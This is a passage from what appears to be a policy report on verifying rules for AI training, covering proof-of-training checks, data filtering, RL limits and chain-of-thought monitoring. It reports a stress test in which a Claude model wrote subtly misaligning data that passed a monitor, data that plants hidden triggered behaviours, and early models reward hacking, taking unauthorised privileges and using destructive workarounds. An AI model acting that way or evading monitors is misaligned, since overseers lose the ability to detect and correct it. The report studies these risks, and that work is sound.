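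The method was designed for disputes over who had trained a model, where a thief would want to spend less than the true owner had. But a developer hiding a violation might be willing to spend more than the run itself cost. Researchers have since shown that forged records can pass early schemes of this kind, and Choi and colleagues responded with two further checks.

One check uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint was saved just after training on a given batch of text, its loss on that batch should be unusually low compared with its loss on similar text it has not seen. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data without retraining. The other check requires the developer to hash its whole dataset and use the result to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Changing a single character of the dataset would change both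 the weights and the order, which makes it much harder to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and confirmed the memory effect on models of up to a billion parameters. They report that the new checks use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. The memory test cannot reveal text that the developer left out of the transcript, because the verifier does not know what to look for. Re-running a segment can reveal such text, but the verifier may miss a modest amount confined to a few segments.

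### Exact repetition and continuous records

Any tolerance for rounding differences leaves some room for cheating. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) removes the need for this tolerance with software that makes different types of chip add numbers in the same order, so an honest repetition matches the original to the last bit. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model this way took about 60% longer on an Nvidia A100.

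Verde was built for customers who rent computing from companies they do not trust. Two companies do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The scheme at least doubles the total compute and requires one of the two companies to be honest, so it would not suit a single developer working in secret. But being able to repeat a run exactly would be useful to any verifier, because even the smallest mismatch would then need an explanation.

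Transcripts of large models would take up a lot of storage. A common training method keeps running statistics twice the size of the weights, and a verifier needs both to resume the run. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 12 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take 12 petabytes. With fewer checkpoints, the verifier would have to repeat longer segments of the run.

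*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's own chips do most of the checking during the run. After every update, the software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data. It also picks 1% of the updates at random and repeats them immediately. If a developer falsified 230 updates, the chance that none of them would be repeated is about one in ten. The verifier later checks the chain of signed records, which takes far less computing power than training.

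Liu and Sharma ran the largest test of re-execution so far, on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The weak point is the sealed program that signs the records on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter the program, extract its code or imitate it. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making published research easier to trust, but it is much riskier when the developer is a government with skilled hackers and full control of the machine.

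### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let a verifier check a training run without repeating any of it. The developer translates the computation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. These numbers include the weights and the data, but the verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing them. The guarantee is mathematical, so the verifier does not have to trust a chip or rely on a sample.

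The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Ordinary training uses fast, imprecise arithmetic, while these proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers and must account for every intermediate result. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), described in its paper as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, took less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Kaizen, a later system, needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved.

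Proofs of fine-tuning now take less computation. They mostly cover a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which greatly reduces what the developer has to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per update, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey that includes its own measurements, cites two to four minutes per update for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. The 13-billion-parameter case did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory but did fit on one with 80.

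A proof about only the finished model takes less computation than a proof about the whole run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a code similar to a hash. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the committed model has on it. The developer cannot tune the weights to the text because it committed to them before seeing it. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. Such a proof could help enforce a rule on loss, but not a rule on data or methods, and it does not show that the committed model is the most capable one the developer has.

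The last column of the table compares these methods by applying each one's overhead to a 17-day run, which is about how long Chinchilla would take to train on 1,000 H100s. This assumes that the overhead stays the same at that size, which nobody has tested.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Effect on a 17-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: re-run segments | ResNet-50, roughly 25 million parameters | Almost none for the developer | Still 17 days; the verifier's work depends on how many segments it repeats |
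| Choi and colleagues: memory test | 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute | Still 17 days; about 5 hours of checking on the same chips |
| Arun and colleagues: exact repetition | 1 billion | About 60% more time | 27 days |
| Liu and Sharma: continuous records | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | 20 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion, with most weights fixed | About 1,000 times the update | 46 years |

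Even the 46 years is probably optimistic, because pretraining changes every weight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, describes a more selective use of proofs called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves once that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions and get proven answers without seeing the data or weights. This would suit rules on data, but the initial proof still has to cover the training.

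### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative to repeating the computation. A processor can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor then uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of exactly which program it ran, a process called attestation. A developer could train a model in enclaves and give the verifier signed statements about the code and data.

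Xia and colleagues describe the method as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements, and a developer keeps its chips for years. Shavit's system also relies on attestation to show that a chip is running the logging firmware, so it needs physical inspections as well.

A government may also suspect that a foreign chipmaker has built in a secret way to turn the logging off. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the security components so that both sides can examine it. Google has produced a component with a public design in its OpenTitan project, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. However, a public design does not prove that the factory built the chip to match it.

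### What is still unproved

No one has proved that a false transcript is hard to construct. Shavit defined what a secure test would have to achieve but left finding one to others, and Choi and colleagues call their own methods heuristics. Shavit does see one advantage for the verifier, which is that the developer must commit to its records before it knows which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A test might then deter a developer that could have beaten it with advance knowledge.

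RL is the largest gap in what the tests cover. The check that fixes the order of the data in advance cannot work when the model writes its own training data during the run, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to RL. Liu and Sharma's records could in principle cover any update to the weights, including those made in RL. They would show which attempts the model learned from, but not whether it produced and scored them as the developer described. A rule limiting RL on certain tasks would need both kinds of information.

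The experiments are also tiny compared with the runs that rules are meant to cover. Liu and Sharma measured their overhead on two chips over 100 million tokens. For their largest model, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, some 80 million times less than California's threshold of 10²⁶. A run on tens of thousands of chips involves hardware failures, restarts and changes to the settings, and an honest developer would have to record them all in the transcript accurately enough for someone else to repeat them.

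### Keeping the developer's secrets

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the whole transcript and will keep it safe. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, suggests using outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy. That could work within one country, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept it from each other.

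Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The developer at first gives the verifier only hashes of its data, hyperparameters and checkpoints. The verifier chooses which segments of the training run to test, and the developer loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the segments and reports only whether the transcript passed. It can then run programs that check the transcript against the rules, for example by examining a sample of the data or testing the final model on a benchmark. The cluster has no permanent storage, so it keeps none of the data afterwards.

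The verifier must be able to trust the machine's results, and the developer must be able to trust that no other information leaves it. A neutral party could run the machine, or the two sides could oversee it together. It would also need the same kinds of chip that the developer used, which may be hard to obtain if the developer designs its own.

Such a cluster would have to be large. In the earlier example, the verifier repeats 45 segments out of 1,000. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than MIRI's treaty would allow for an entire run. At 40% utilisation, it would occupy about 1,300 H100s for 100 days. The verifier could check fewer segments or let the developer repeat some of them on its own chips, but either would weaken the test.

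Zero-knowledge proofs need no shared cluster, but they hide only part of a training run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training hides the data and the weights but reveals the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof is about. The procedure is often a trade secret, and it is also what the verifier would inspect under a rule on hyperparameters or methods.

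Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the secret material inside a secure facility and release only a harmless conclusion, such as whether the developer had followed a rule. It could answer questions that are hard to check with a fixed program, such as whether a training method counts as forbidden. In 2025 they thought it could be ready in one to four years. Both sides would have to trust the model, and it would have to resist the developer's attempts to manipulate it through the documents it read.

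## Rules on what the training data contain

A verifier who can see a developer's training data still needs a rule that specifies what the data may contain. Compute rules treat all text alike, so a cookery book adds as much to the compute total as a virology paper of the same length. A data rule can target the knowledge that makes a model dangerous, but the forbidden content is hard to find among billions of documents and hard to keep out of the model afterwards.

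### Bans, screening and disclosure

A ban forbids training on some class of content, such as code for exploiting security flaws or the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Under a strict reading, a developer breaches the ban if it trains on even one forbidden document, however hard it tried to remove them all.

A duty to screen requires the developer to look for hazardous documents and remove those it finds. The developer breaches this duty by skipping the screen or using one below the required standard, but not by missing a document that an adequate screen would also have missed. China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical standard, sets a rule of this kind for unlawful content. It requires developers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must also check at least 4,000 random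 items from the dataset, and at least 96% must pass. These tests may work for content that is common online, but a dataset could pass both and still contain a great deal of rare weapons knowledge.

A disclosure rule requires developers to state what data they trained on, and they break it only if the statement is false or incomplete. A company could train a model on exploit code and comply by saying so.

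### What a good screen leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents and one in 10,000 is hazardous. The developer runs a screen that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1 million | 9,999 million |
| Removed | 950,000 | about 100 million |
| Left in the dataset | 50,000 | about 9,900 million |

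This developer would breach a strict ban 50,000 times. A workable ban therefore has to tolerate some hazardous documents, for example by setting a maximum number per billion, which makes it much like a duty to screen.

Fewer than one in 100 of the removed documents is hazardous, because the original dataset has far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. The developer could recover most of the harmless ones by running the removed documents through a second screen. If that screen had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would return about 99 million harmless documents to the dataset. It would also return 47,500 hazardous ones, nearly doubling the number of hazardous documents in the dataset.

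An auditor would struggle to check the result by sampling. After the first screen, about one document in 198,000 is hazardous, so a sample of 4,000 would probably contain none. The auditor would need to read nearly 600,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show only that the screen was imperfect.

The error rates here are assumptions, and real ones are hard to measure. Researchers at Anthropic compared methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they had a language model write some. The most accurate classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it needed too much computation to run on the whole dataset. When they added it as a second step after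 a classifier that needed less, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real ones. A regulator who certified screens by their test scores could be misled in the same way.

### Experiments on leaving data out

Several teams have trained models without a class of hazardous material and measured the effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology (knowledge that could help either medicine or a weapons programme). Chen and colleagues removed the text about weapons that their classifier found. Two other teams trained specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of words. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi,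 Durrant and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data for a DNA model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for a family of protein models.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Data left out | Effect on the targeted ability |
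|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8–9% of documents, under the stronger filter | No better than chance on the stricter of two tests |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Text a classifier scored as harmful | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gets 25% |
| Brixi and colleagues | 7 billion and 40 billion | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Predictions about human viruses' proteins unrelated to laboratory results |
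| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Up to 4.8% of protein entries | Worse on viral proteins, most of all in the largest models |

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that exclusion can work in a language model. It compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same design, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and the stronger filter removed all of them. On a test of the excluded knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did better on multiple-choice questions, but those can give clues to the answer. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original multiple-choice version of the test.

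O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, and the screening took less than 1% of the compute used for training. But dropping 8–9% of all documents to remove one narrow topic is imprecise, and the researchers say they chose to err on the side of removing too much. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the final phase of pretraining, which cut the share removed from that phase from 9.4% to 5%. A ban covering many topics would need this kind of precision to avoid losing a large part of the dataset. Hazardous material is far more concentrated in the removed documents than in the original dataset, so they also need protecting, and the researchers chose not to release theirs.

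The effect in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. Filtering lowered the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of a third because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. At their chosen setting, they found no significant loss on tests of prose, programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but overly strict filtering mainly damaged performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the result does not show how well the filter would work on a much more capable model.

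Evo 2 shows why a rule might target data when compute thresholds miss a model. By the usual formula, training its 40-billion-parameter version took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although it exceeds the lower threshold that the revoked US order had set for biological models. Certain viruses were excluded from Evo 2's training data, and Brixi and colleagues confirmed that the model had high perplexity on them, meaning that it predicted their sequences poorly. It was still competitive with leading protein models at predicting how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins. The exclusion also hinders legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who want to predict viral mutations.

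Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it is uncertain how much capability the model lost by excluding them. Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering hardly changed the models' loss on non-viral proteins, but it raised the loss on viral ones, and the gap widened as the models grew. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries, had nearly two thirds of the effect of removing 42 times as many entries.

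Averaging results across virus families can make such a filter look more thorough than it is. In the largest protein model, more than three quarters of the damage to language modelling came from a single family, the retroviruses. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the model had become worse at predicting the effects of mutations only for that family. For two other families, filtering made almost no difference. A regulator who wanted a model to perform poorly on every dangerous virus would have to test each family separately.

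Filtering also seems better suited to facts than to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which models trained without toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime does not depend on any particular fact. If this hypothesis is correct, a data ban would be a reasonable way to limit weapons knowledge but a poor way to prevent bad conduct. None of these experiments tested exploit code. A model might work out how to attack a program from general programming skill, and no ban could remove that skill without making the model useless to programmers.

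### Getting the knowledge back

A model trained without hazardous data can learn from it later. O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo the effect of their own filter by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. These models withstood the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected only by changes made after pretraining. The attack was still small, at about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

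Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo that filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that longer fine-tuning would cost little, but argue that obtaining the text may be the obstacle. They used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents. That collection, related ones and their tests had cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

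Much of the data for biological models is public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the smaller version of Evo 2, whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning the model for less than one hour on an H100 lowered its perplexity on some viruses excluded from its training data to the level it had on harmless DNA. Perplexity also fell on closely related viruses that were not in the fine-tuning data, so a ban that covered only named species would leave a gap. The effect was much weaker for more distant relatives.

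The model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took longer to recover. After about 29 H100-hours of fine-tuning, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but greatly narrowed the gap with models trained on unfiltered data. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal activations contained useful information about viral mutations before any fine-tuning, so a filtered model may have learned something relevant even if its answers are poor.

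Maiwald and colleagues could measure recovery more exactly because they had an unfiltered version of each model for comparison. Restoring the largest filtered model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than $80 of computing. MIRI's draft treaty would allow over 4,000 times as much computing for post-training. The computing needed rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, fine-tuning only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, also recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations.

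Whether fine-tuning can undo the effect of a ban on certain training data depends a good deal on who holds the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control fine-tuning and monitor how customers use the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with the excluded data and a rented chip can train the model on it.

Users can also include the missing knowledge in their questions. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A search tool could provide such passages automatically. The team had some success with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

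This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, since the person asking could read it without a model. The weakness can even help a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted researchers.

### Data that looks harmless

Bans and screening duties both depend on someone being able to recognise harmful data by examining it. Two studies from late 2026 show that examination can miss data that do harm by changing the model's behaviour rather than by teaching it dangerous facts.

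*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic has other defences. If rules required developers to screen their training data, a developer determined to cheat could likewise practise against any official screen it was able to run as often as it liked, so a verifier would have to keep at least part of the screen secret.

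Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that remains even if the screen is secret. Some data had little or no effect when a model trained on it alone, but gave the model a hidden behaviour once the researchers added clean data. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the original data never answered in German. A model trained on the same data plus clean examples answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a particular name, and never in response to the comparison prompts. The training data contained no German words. In a more worrying case, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed the same.

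These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and nobody has shown the effect when pretraining a large one. They are still evidence against a convenient form of regulation in which each supplier has its dataset certified once and developers combine certified datasets freely. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing or filtering data in isolation may miss the danger. A verifier would have to consider the whole mixture, and probably test the trained model as well.

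### Checking a model for forbidden data

An outsider who has the finished model but not its training data can start by testing the model on the material the developer says it excluded. If that material is a group of viruses, the model should have high perplexity on their genomes, as Evo 2 did. In principle, the developer could prove that the perplexity is high without handing over the weights, using the kind of zero-knowledge proof that Liang and colleagues built for a model's loss.

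Such a test is good at exposing a crude lie but cannot settle a disputed case. A model that does well on the forbidden topic may have learned it from permitted data, as the protein models partly did. A developer could also train a model on forbidden data and then teach it to do badly on the test.

Membership inference is a narrower test of whether the model trained on a particular document. Like the memory test by Choi and colleagues, it looks for an unusually low loss, but without a checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the document. The tester has to allow for how predictable the text is, because a model may have a lower loss on a formulaic contract it has never seen than on a strange poem it trained on. The obvious solution is to compare the document with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen.

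Membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, works poorly on large language models. A document typically appears only once or a few times among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so it has little effect on the model. Web pages also quote and copy one another, so most of a document's text may be in the training data even if the document itself is not. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several such tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older documents that were in the training data with newer ones that were not, so the tests were partly detecting when the text was written.

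Membership inference is more reliable for text that the model was trained on many times, and testers can gain some accuracy by pooling results across a whole collection of documents. Pooled results might support a claim that a developer trained on an entire database of forbidden sequences. Membership inference would provide only weak evidence about a single document, and it can't be used to test for documents the verifier doesn't know exist.

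A verifier with access to the developer's training transcript can test whether the run used the declared dataset. Showing that the developer added nothing else is harder, because a verifier who repeats only a sample of the training segments can easily miss a small addition. If a run on 10 billion documents were divided into 1,000 segments, the collection that *Deep Ignorance* used to attack its own models would take up about 0.25% of one segment.

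The declaration must also cover post-training, since that is when a developer could most easily add data it had left out of pretraining. For RL, the developer could complete the declaration only after the run. Text from a teacher model is also difficult to cover, because a teacher trained on pathogen data could pass some of that knowledge on to a student model whose developer never handled the original documents. A ban would have to specify whether the developer must screen the teacher's output or whether the teacher must have been trained under the same rule.

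### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, whether or not the models pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

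In the template, the developer gives the types of data and their approximate size, names the large public datasets, and describes other sources, such as data from users and text written by AI models. For material collected from the web, the developer lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies may list fewer. The developer also describes how it removed illegal content.

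This summary was designed mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, while protecting trade secrets. It is poorly suited to finding hazardous content. It might show that a developer copied a large scientific archive, but not whether papers on dangerous pathogens remained in the dataset after screening. If those papers came from a small specialist website, the summary might not list it. The Act's preamble says that the EU's AI Office should check whether the developer has published the summary, without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The summary is also due only when the model goes on the market, which is too late to stop the training run.

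Disclosures would be more useful if they described how developers screen their training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they judged the result. A regulator could require developers to disclose these details without handing over the data, and could then compare them with the model's performance on the excluded topic.

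### Controlling biological data at the source

If fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge for less than $100, access to the data matters more than the contents of any one training run. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting types of pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type could be expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities if a developer trained on it. The proposal includes a system for governing newly created data. It builds on a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar Conference. More than 100 researchers at that meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as developing bioweapons.

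Tiers would replace screening with control over access. A laboratory knows what it has measured and could label the data when it creates them, so nobody would have to find a million hazardous documents among 10 billion. The main violations would be sharing restricted data without permission and using them outside the permitted setting. A verifier could check access records at a limited number of institutions before any training took place.

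Evidence from protein models gives this approach some support. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to become good at modelling its proteins, and did not readily gain this ability from data on other families. Restricting data on the most dangerous families might therefore leave research on the rest mostly unaffected. But the controls would do nothing about a family that nobody had thought to restrict.

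Data that are already public are harder to restrict, because a government cannot recall every copy. Most of the relevant protein sequences fall into this category. Controls would be more effective on valuable data that do not yet exist, such as future laboratory measurements of how particular changes affect a virus. The benefit of these controls would grow slowly, as the restricted data became more important than the public data.

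Restricting data also makes it harder for outsiders to judge models trained on it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological models before they become widely available, warns that proprietary and state-controlled datasets create uncertainty about what a model can do. An evaluator might test the public version of a model and find it harmless, but be unable to tell how much a government laboratory could improve it with restricted data. The article therefore argues that evaluations should allow for abilities a model could plausibly gain from more biological data.

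## Rules on hyperparameters and training methods

Two developers with the same data and compute can produce very different models by choosing different settings and methods. A rule could limit those choices directly. Shavit gives the example of the fraction of training steps that use RL. This fraction depends heavily on what the rule counts, even though it sounds easy to read off a developer's records.

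### The share of reinforcement learning

This example uses an invented model with 100 billion parameters. It pretrains on 10 trillion tokens in a million steps, each of which is one update to the weights. The RL stage that follows has 20,000 steps, each training on 20 million tokens, for a total of 400 billion. As in the earlier example, the model trains on one attempt in ten, so it generates 4 trillion tokens. Chips tend to run less efficiently when a model is generating text, so the example assumes 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for everything else.

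| What the rule counts | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Tokens trained on | 10 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 4% |
| Tokens, including discarded attempts | 10 trillion | 4 trillion | 29% |
| FLOP, including writing | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 15% |
| H100-hours | 4.2 million | 2.4 million | 36% |

Under a cap of 10%, this run would be legal by the first two measures and illegal by the other three. The number of steps is the easiest measure to manipulate. If the developer puts twice as many tokens into each RL step, the number of RL steps halves and their share falls to 1%, though the model trains on the same amount of text. FLOP is the most sensible measure because it tracks the amount of computation done, and the developer needs the figure anyway for a rule on total compute.

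Another weakness of any cap on RL's share of training is that a developer can meet it by doing more pretraining instead of less RL. The developer in the example could get from 15% of FLOP to 10% by pretraining on 56% more tokens, and would then do just as much RL as before on a more capable model. An absolute limit on RL compute avoids this.

A rule that limits the share of reinforcement learning (RL) in training must define RL. A developer can have a model write many attempts, keep the best and fine-tune the model on them as if they were ordinary examples. This has some of the same effects as RL, but a narrow definition would not cover it. A developer could also apply RL to a teacher model and train a student model on the teacher's answers. The student's own RL share would then be zero.

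Setting the limit would also be difficult, because leading developers have mostly not disclosed their current split between RL and pretraining. Epoch AI's figure of 90–99% for pretraining dates from the drafting of the AI Act. RL's share has grown since, but a regulator would have to collect the figures from developers before it could choose a sensible limit.

One reason to limit RL is that it has made models much more capable at programming and mathematics. Rules might also limit RL alongside pretraining, because Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining loss would push developers towards RL. Another reason is that RL can reinforce reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic says it has reduced but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking.

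The same report suggests that the content of the RL tasks matters at least as much as the amount. After early versions of the model behaved badly in internal use, Anthropic added RL tasks that penalised conduct such as taking unauthorised privileges and using destructive workarounds. A cap on all RL would have counted this safety training towards the developer's limit.

### Model size, training tokens and task length

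A cap on the number of parameters is meant to limit general ability. It is very easy to check but also easy to work around, because developers can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. Under the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using ten times Chinchilla's compute and increasing size and data equally lowers the loss to 1.86. If the model were capped at 70 billion parameters, the developer could reach the same loss by training on about 11 trillion tokens, using no more than that same tenfold compute. The cap would prevent only much larger improvements, since the formula keeps the loss of a model that size above 1.77 regardless of how much data it is trained on.

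A small model can also make up for its size by writing out more reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a shorter one. The small model cost more to run but was easier to monitor. A parameter cap might therefore make models easier to monitor, even if it did little to limit their capability.

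A cap on training tokens is harder to offset with a larger model than a cap on parameters is to offset with more data. If a rule held Chinchilla's data at 1.4 trillion tokens, reaching a loss of 1.86 would take about 24 trillion parameters, according to the formula, and 34 times as much compute as increasing both parameters and data. That is far outside the range where the formula has been tested, so only the broad contrast is reliable. But a token cap treats all text alike, and developers would respond by choosing better text. If the rule counted only distinct tokens, they could also train on the same ones repeatedly. A compute cap already limits parameters and tokens together, so separate caps would mostly dictate how developers divide their compute between the two.

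Rules could limit the length of RL tasks because a model that practises on projects lasting days may learn to work for long periods without supervision. This ability is useful to customers, but it would also help a model pursue something its developer does not want. There is little direct evidence that longer tasks cause this danger. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. This is mildly reassuring, although the length of a model's reasoning is different from the length of its tasks.

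Task length is also ambiguous. A task might take a programmer eight hours and a model twenty minutes, and the rule would have to specify which figure counts. Under either measure, a developer could divide a two-day project into sixteen one-hour tasks, each starting from the notes and files left by the one before. Every task would comply, but the model could still learn to sustain work on a long project.

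### Reasoning that nobody can read

Other proposed limits would protect people's ability to see what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's chain of thought offers a rare chance to catch it planning to misbehave. The paper's contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. Models that cheat often write something as plain as "Let's hack".

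The argument depends on the structure of a transformer, in which each token passes through a stack of layers and information moves only upwards. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only as a written token. Any long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which people can usually read because the model learned to write by predicting human language. Korbak and colleagues caution that a model may leave out its real reasons when a task is easy enough to do without writing, and that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning.

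They also warned that monitoring could stop working as training changed. Heavy use of RL might make the chain of thought drift away from legible English, and developers might train it to look good. New architectures might let a model reason in latent space, using its internal numbers rather than words. A rule against such architectures needs a way to tell them from ordinary ones, since every model does some computation that nobody can read.

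*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without an interpretable step such as written text. A standard model with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps in a row before it must write a token. Running each token through all the layers twice would raise that to 200. A design that passed its internal state from each token to the next over 10,000 tokens could raise it to a million. A limit of ten times today's depth would leave room for ordinary growth and still rule out this last design.

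A limit on opaque serial depth works only if developers cannot pass off internal numbers as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a step as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as prose or code. The developer must not then add outputs that lack such a meaning, or modify the model to treat the words as a code for something else. Across models with public weights, the depth measured this way mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

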